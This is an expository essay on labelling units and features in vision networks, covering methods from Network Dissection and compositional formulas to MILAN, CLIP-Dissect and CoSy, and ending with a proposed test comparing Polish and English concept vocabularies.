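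*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a pilot study of 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw four unlabeled generated images for each feature and briefly described what the images had in common. They also scored the clarity of the theme from 1 to 4. To measure agreement, the researchers converted the descriptions into vectors with CLIP and measured how spread out the vectors were. This method needs no fixed list of concepts, but its results depend on which descriptions CLIP places close together. The researchers wanted to compare three ways of generating the images, and the people and both AI models gave the highest scores to the same one. Clearer images could make a feature look more coherent without representing it more faithfully.

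### From human judgements to missing categories

Whether people understand most of what the inventories miss depends partly on how much human judgements prove. A description based on top images can be convincing even for a random mixture of units, as with the apparent head detector in Zhou and colleagues' rotation experiment. The prediction and odd-one-out tasks guard against this better because they have right answers. But accuracy fell sharply on Zimmermann and colleagues' harder images, so answering correctly for images at the extremes of a unit's activation is not enough to show that people understand the unit.

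"Unmatched" also means different things in different studies. A BERT cluster is unmatched if 11% of its words fall outside a category, but a unit in Network Dissection can match with an IoU of 0.05, even if most of its active area lies outside the concept. The strict rule leaves out clusters that a slightly broader category would fit, while the lenient one names units that people would describe differently. The share of BERT clusters without a WordNet match therefore can't be used to estimate the share of image units that Broden lacks a concept for.

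The participants may also have had much in common with the people who made the inventories. Zimmermann and colleagues accepted workers only from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, partly to ensure that they knew English well. Dalvi and colleagues do not describe their three annotators' languages or backgrounds in their account of the task, but the labels include American football, cricket and *Game of Thrones*. Someone unfamiliar with these might have called those clusters meaningless, and someone with different knowledge might have understood some of the 36 clusters that the annotators could not. Agreement among people with a shared background shows only that they recognise the pattern, and people elsewhere might not.

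A comparison between two studies suggests that many unmatched image units make some sense to people. Godfrey and colleagues found that far fewer units in ConvNeXt than in ResNet-50 matched a Broden concept. Yet in Zimmermann and colleagues' prediction task, people did only slightly worse on ConvNeXt than on ResNet-50. If only matched units made sense to people, the difference should have been much larger. This evidence is indirect because the two studies tested different sets of units. Since Zimmermann and colleagues published participants' responses for each unit, a researcher could run Network Dissection on their 767 units and check whether people predict the unlabelled ones as well as the labelled ones.

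## What larger, open and non-English vocabularies change

People can describe many units that match nothing in Broden, so some units may be unlabelled only because the list lacks the right concept. Since 2020, researchers have combined Broden's labels into formulas, added more general categories from WordNet, and replaced the list with free text or thousands of English words. The resulting descriptions often fit better than a single label did. But most open-vocabulary methods describe every unit, whether or not a good description exists.

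### Combining existing labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Broden's labels but allowed a unit to match a logical formula combining them, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". OR merges the masks of two concepts, AND keeps only the pixels they share, and AND NOT removes one concept's pixels from another's mask. The score is still the IoU, but between the unit's mask and the formula's mask.

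There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that trying every formula in their setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The beam search finds the ten best single labels, extends each with other labels, keeps the ten best results and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. It can miss the best formula if the shorter formulas that lead to it are not among the ten kept.

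Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, with 1,105 concepts from the ADE part of Broden. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one label per unit, as in Network Dissection, to 0.099 with up to ten. One unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-label formula, which combined pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17.

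A formula can also raise an unlabelled unit above the 0.04 threshold. Take the earlier unit with 5,000 active locations spread evenly over 13 classes of the same size, which got no label. A formula that joins ten of the classes with OR shares 3,846 locations with the unit:

$$IoU = \frac{3{,}846}{50{,}000 + 5{,}000 - 3{,}846} \approx 0.075$$

Someone still has to look at the formula and the pictures to decide whether the classes belong together, and Mu and Andreas did this for 128 randomly chosen units:

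| What the unit responds to | Units |
|---|---|
| One theme, described by related labels | 50 |
| One theme, described by labels that seem unrelated | 28 |
| A narrower version of a Broden concept | 10 |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 |

The 28 units in the second row may well respond to concepts missing from the list. For example, the pictures for the seemingly random formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all contain vertical rails, which Broden's annotators did not label. "Vertical rails" is an ordinary English phrase, so the missing label does not reflect a missing term. The 40 units in the last row fit the view that some units have no single category. These counts rest on the researchers' own reading of the pictures.

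Mu and Andreas also tested a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their concepts were mainly parts of speech and the 2,000 most common words in the dataset. When a well-explained unit was active, the image network's predictions tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.31 between IoU and accuracy), but the language network's tended to be less accurate (−0.60). Many of the language network's well-explained units followed crude rules, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. Whether a close match with a list of concepts is a sign of a good network therefore depends on which concepts are on the list.

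### More general labels from WordNet

In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu (2022) added concepts without new annotation. They linked 672 of Broden's object labels to WordNet synsets, then built a mask for each hypernym by merging the masks of the synsets below it. For example, the masks for dogs, cats and other animals are merged into a mask for "animal". This raised the number of concepts from 672 to 1,177.

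They tested the larger list on networks trained to recognise places. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that matched by IoU came from the added hypernyms, even at low thresholds. This does not show how many unlabelled units the hypernyms explain, because it counts concepts rather than newly labelled units, and a unit that already matches "dog" may also match "animal".

The size of a general category also limits its IoU, so the categories at the very top of WordNet's tree probably cover too much of the images to label any unit.

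Massidda and Bacciu proposed another measure, which doesn't penalise activity outside the concept. It is the share of the concept's pixels at which the unit is on:

$$\sigma_L = \frac{\text{pixels where the unit is on and the concept is present}}{\text{pixels where the concept is present}}$$

If a unit is active at 5,000 pixels, including all 100 pixels of a small concept, the IoU is only 0.02 but $\sigma_L$ is 1. $\sigma_L$ can therefore reveal several concepts in a polysemantic unit that the IoU misses. However, a high $\sigma_L$ does not show what the unit responds to at the other 4,900 pixels.

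The added categories also inherit WordNet's gaps, so a mask for "cat" built this way would leave kittens out.

### Free descriptions learned from people

A formula can only use concepts that annotators have already outlined. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) trained a program called MILAN to write short phrases instead. They took about 20,000 units from seven image networks and showed crowd workers the 15 image regions that activated each unit most. Three workers described each unit in a sentence, which gave 60,000 descriptions.

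MILAN uses two models trained on these descriptions. One estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write the description *d* for a unit's image regions *E*. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write it for any unit at all. MILAN generates likely descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The second term favours specific descriptions over phrases that would fit almost any unit. The researchers set its weight, $\lambda$, to 0.2. One resulting description was "splashes of water", which has no clear equivalent in the lists that Network Dissection and Mu and Andreas used.

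To evaluate MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of the training data and compared the descriptions of its units with what people had written. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning with the help of a language model. They also published the average agreement between people who described the same unit:

| Network and training data | Network Dissection | Formulas | MILAN | Between people |
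|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN did best, but the low agreement between people makes the scores hard to interpret. For one unit, three people wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The first is a list of different things, the second is a shape they share, and the third is a single kind of animal. The same pictures could therefore be taken as evidence of either a polysemantic unit or a unit with one clear category.

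MILAN also has a limited vocabulary, even though it generates free text. In tests on held-out units, it used about 1,000 different words, compared with about 4,600 in the human descriptions. For new concepts, it sometimes produced a wrong name, such as "noodle dishes" for brass instruments, or a vague phrase, such as "similar color patterns".

Hernandez and colleagues used the descriptions to compare the importance of different kinds of unit. They removed units from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, each time starting with those whose descriptions contained the most words of one part of speech, such as nouns or adjectives. Accuracy fell faster when they removed units described with many adjectives or prepositions than when they removed units described with many nouns or units chosen at random. Broden consists mostly of nouns, so it may be worst at naming some of the units that matter most.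 Another possible reason for the faster drop is that units described with adjectives are most common in the early layers, on which every later layer depends.

Removing units described with very dissimilar words, such as a unit for dog faces and cupcakes, did less harm than removing random units. If those units are polysemantic, the network seems to rely on them less, and searching for a hidden category behind each one would be a poor use of time.

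### Thousands of English words

MILAN needs people to describe some units before it can describe new ones. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. It runs a set of unlabelled pictures through the network and records each unit's average activation on each picture. CLIP scores the same pictures against every word on a list, and the method labels each unit with the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. The list is a plain text file, by default the 20,000 most common English words, so a researcher can change the vocabulary without annotating any pictures.

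Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit stands for one class and its correct name is known. They measured how close each label was to that name, with 1 for identical meanings:

| Method | Word list | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | 0.295 |
| MILAN | None | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 0.420 |
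| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 0.416 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 10,000 common words | 0.470 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet's class names | 0.975 |

Longer lists of common words gave better labels, but using the right words helped far more. The 1,000 class names did much better than 20,000 common words, and 3,000 common words did no better than Broden's labels. Part of CLIP-Dissect's advantage over Network Dissection does not come from vocabulary. When both methods used Broden's labels and pictures on the last layer of a network trained on places, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the units correctly and Network Dissection named 44%.

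CLIP-Dissect can name a unit's category correctly even when none of the pictures show that category. Using a collection of small photographs with no dogs or birds, it named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It correctly named one heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The method is therefore less dependent on its pictures, but a label can rest on CLIP's associations between words and images instead of on examples of the category.

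In 2024, the same research group introduced Describe-and-Dissect, a method that needs no word list. One model captions the images that activate a unit most, and a language model summarises the captions as several candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws pictures for each candidate, and the method keeps the candidate whose pictures activate the unit most strongly. In the group's tests, raters chose its descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those of the strongest alternative.

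### A description for every unit

Unlike Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect normally has no threshold. It gives each unit the best-scoring word on its list, so every unit gets a label. A unit that responds to something without a name therefore gets a wrong or vague label, and a table of results no longer shows that anything is missing. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, for example, CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "music" although human annotators could find no clear theme in its pictures. It labelled another "zebra" although the unit probably responds to stripes.

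People can detect some of these failures. Oikarinen and Weng asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a label described the ten pictures that most activate a unit. The labels averaged 3.57, compared with 2.61 for words chosen at random from the list. A random word should fit hardly any unit, so the raters were fairly lenient, and an average of 3.57 is weaker evidence that the labels fit than it would be with stricter raters.

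Oikarinen and Weng also tried to bring back a threshold. Two people had scored the labels of 500 units, giving 1 point for a good fit, 0.5 for a partial fit and 0 for a poor one, and the average was 0.655. The researchers chose a minimum similarity score so that the units above it averaged at least 0.75. About 70% of the units in a ResNet-18 and 78% in a ResNet-50 passed. The researchers called the remaining 20% to 30% "uninterpretable".

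This term is too strong for the evidence. The labels of units below the threshold still averaged 0.53, so many of them fitted at least partly. A low score can also mean that the list lacks the right word, that a phrase would work better than a word, or that CLIP doesn't recognise the concept. The first two problems could also occur with Broden, but the third is new because it comes from using a second network to explain the one being studied.

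### Birds and custom lists

CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the picture a unit is active. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) combined an open list of concepts with the masks and formulas of the earlier methods. The user writes the list, and a segmentation model assigns one of its concepts to every pixel of every picture. A search then finds the formula of up to three concepts that best matches the unit's mask. The method divides each unit's activations into five ranges and finds a formula for each, rather than looking only at the strongest activations.

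La Rosa and Gilpin compared three approaches on the 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. The first used ADE's pictures and human labels, which contain little about birds. The second, "closed" approach used a segmentation model limited to the categories of COCO, a dataset of everyday objects, where the only label for any of these species is "bird". The third used an open list with the names of species, colours and parts of birds. The researchers also asked 100 people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they aligned with the pictures and how relevant they were to the task:

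| Approach | IoU, weakest activations | IoU, strongest activations | Alignment | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE's labels and pictures | 0.248 | 0.052 | 3.17 | 1.51 |
| Closed | 0.388 | 0.029 | 3.83 | 2.59 |
| Open | 0.357 | 0.077 | 3.32 | 4.30 |

At the strongest activations, the closed approach's concepts covered 67% of the units' active area on average, but the units were active on only 3% of the area those concepts covered. The label "bird" fits nearly every picture and is too broad to describe a unit that responds to one species. People still gave these explanations the highest rating for alignment, presumably because "bird" is correct for any picture of a bird. Asking people only whether a description fits the pictures can therefore reward vague labels.

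ADE's labels failed in a different way, by producing misleadingly high scores for irrelevant concepts. For example, "pool table" had an IoU of 0.328 in a network trained only on birds.

La Rosa and Gilpin refined the open list using knowledge of the task, so its size alone does not explain its advantage. On a network trained to recognise places, where ADE's labels suit the pictures, the open approach scored only slightly higher at the strongest activations, with an IoU of 0.079 against 0.070 for human labels.

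The researchers also show how to improve an open list. One unit's best formula used terms such as "trade name" and "brand", with an IoU of 0.093. The unit's pictures appeared to show shops and shop windows, which were not on the list. When the researchers added these concepts, the search used them and the score rose. A bad suggestion would do no harm, because the search would leave out a concept that didn't raise the score. But someone still has to look at the pictures and think of the missing concept.

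### Testing descriptions with generated pictures

Raters usually see only the pictures that activate a unit most. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) starts from the description instead. An image generator makes pictures of what the description mentions, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. If the description is right, the generated pictures should activate the unit more than the photographs do. The main score, the AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does.

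A perfect description scores 1, and an irrelevant one about 0.5. The researchers first checked this on units in the last layer of four networks, where the class names are the right descriptions. The class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random ones between 0.44 and 0.49.

They then tested 50 randomly chosen units from the second-to-last layer of six networks. Besides MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, they included INVERT, a 2023 method that chooses from the labels of an annotated dataset. CLIP-Dissect could choose from the same kind of labels plus 20,000 common words.

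| Network | Training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet, no labels | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

A fixed list did at least as well as the open vocabulary on every network trained with labels. On DINO, the only network trained without them, the open vocabulary did much better. One would expect this if labels push a network towards the categories they name. But DINO is a single network, INVERT's scores for it varied widely between units, and the two methods also choose labels differently. INVERT also has an advantage throughout the table because it selects the label with the highest AUC, the measure the test uses.

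MILAN, which had agreed best with human descriptions, scored close to chance. Kopf and colleagues point out that it often produces phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw. The test may therefore underrate descriptions of simple visual properties. This may also partly explain why all the methods scored lower in a network's early layers, where such properties are common.

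CoSy also tests whether a unit responds to the concept in its description, but not whether it responds to anything else. Suppose a unit responds to both dogs and cars, and its description is "dog". The generated images of dogs activate the unit strongly, and few of the control photographs contain a dog or a car, so the description scores close to 1 even though it leaves out half of what the unit responds to. A unit whose description scores high may therefore still be polysemantic or respond to a broader category than the description names.

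### Descriptions written by language models

A stricter test of a description is whether it predicts a unit's activations, including where the unit is inactive. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method that uses this test for language models in 2023. They gave GPT-4 passages of text marked with the activations of a unit in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and asked for a short description. Given only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the unit's activation at each word of other passages. The score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations.

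GPT-4's descriptions scored at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's roughly 300,000 units, but the great majority scored poorly. A unit with a low score may still have a category, because GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, described it badly or failed to apply a good description to new text.

Researchers now use language models in the same way to describe the directions that sparse autoencoders find. These descriptions can be convincing but wrong, such as the label "references to coffee" for a feature that responded to the letters "coff". The method needs no list of concepts, but the descriptions depend on how the model that writes them tends to name things, and it may produce familiar themes more readily than unusual ones.

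### Where WordNet remains in use

WordNet is still useful when a study needs to know how concepts are related, because free text doesn't come with a hierarchy. Park and colleagues estimated directions for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma model. Their theory, which Nava and Wyart later re-examined, predicts that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "dog", is at right angles to the direction for the general concept. The measured directions largely fitted this prediction. WordNet supplied both the concepts and the links between them, so the study tested only WordNet's hierarchy.

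La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet to examine differences between labels from people and from their segmentation model. At the strongest activations, the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their labels. They looked for a WordNet hypernym covering both labels in a mismatched pair, but this resolved the mismatch for only 4% of the concepts. Some pairs that mean nearly the same thing, such as "cushion" and "pillow", had no suitable hypernym.

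Comparing sparse autoencoder features with WordNet categories can also mislead because of feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on examples that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on dogs because another feature already represents them. Measured against WordNet's "animal", the first feature would seem to miss every dog, although the two features together cover the category. *HiPACE* (2026), which studies absorption and draws on WordNet, reports a real signal at the level of whole families of features and lists separating parent from child features as a next step. Matching one feature to one synset may therefore be too narrow a test.

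Short fixed lists are also still in use. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) searches a sparse autoencoder for the features that represent a named object, so that a user can add the object to generated pictures or remove it. The experiments cover 20 kinds of object, including birds and horses. A list is enough for this task because the user already knows what to look for, but the search would not find a category that nobody had named.

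Open vocabularies have a related limit, because a word helps only if the model behind the method can recognise what it refers to. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect works well only for concepts and pictures that CLIP handles well. Concept-pedia, a 2025 collection of pictures for more than 165,000 concepts drawn from Wikipedia, suggests that this limit is serious, since it found that models like CLIP do very well on ImageNet but struggle with a more varied, hand-checked set of concepts. ImageNet's categories can therefore still influence a unit's label even when ImageNet supplied neither the words nor the pictures.

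### A test with two languages' own words

None of the studies discussed here labels units with a vocabulary built from the words of a language other than English. MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and the open lists of La Rosa and Gilpin all use English. Translating their lists into Polish would change the words but keep the English categories. For example, Polish *palec*, like Spanish *dedo*, covers both fingers and toes, but a translated list would still have separate entries for them.

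A proper test would use one network, one set of pictures and two lists of the same size, because a longer list has more chances to match a unit, as CLIP-Dissect's results show. English speakers and Polish speakers would each draw up a list independently, then mark their own categories in all the pictures. Polish is a practical choice because plWordNet's builders described Polish vocabulary before linking it to English.

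The researcher would use half of the pictures to find each unit's best label in each list, and the other half to measure how well that label predicts whether the unit is active. For a unit *k*, the advantage of the Polish list is

$$\Delta_k = \text{AUC}_k(\text{best Polish label}) - \text{AUC}_k(\text{best English label})$$

Suppose a unit is active on exactly the pictures that show fingers or toes, and half of those show only fingers and half only toes. "Finger" is present in half of the active pictures and none of the inactive ones, so its AUC is 0.75. *Palec* has an AUC of 1, so $\Delta_k$ is 0.25. The researcher could then repeat the comparison with formulas, and "finger OR toe" would also reach 1, which would mean that English speakers need only a phrase to describe the unit.

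A positive result could still be due to differences between the people who made the lists, not between their languages. A second group of English speakers should therefore draw up a third list and annotate the same pictures. There would be evidence of an effect of language only if the Polish list differed more from the first English list than the two English lists differed from each other. This control matters because Ye and colleagues' small captioning experiment found a modest effect of language.

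The choice of network matters too, since training on ImageNet would give the English list an advantage. A network trained without labels, on photographs not collected by searching for English nouns, would be fairer. Researchers could run a version with less work by giving CLIP-Dissect two word lists and replacing CLIP with a multilingual model. But such a model may handle English better than Polish, so the English list could score higher for reasons unrelated to the network under study, a problem that human annotation avoids.

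Most everyday categories, such as dogs and cars, would appear on both lists, so the average of $\Delta_k$ over all units would probably be small even if a few units matched Polish category boundaries. The researcher should therefore look at those units one by one. Among hundreds of units, some will match the Polish list better by chance, so those with the largest advantage would need to be tested again on new pictures.
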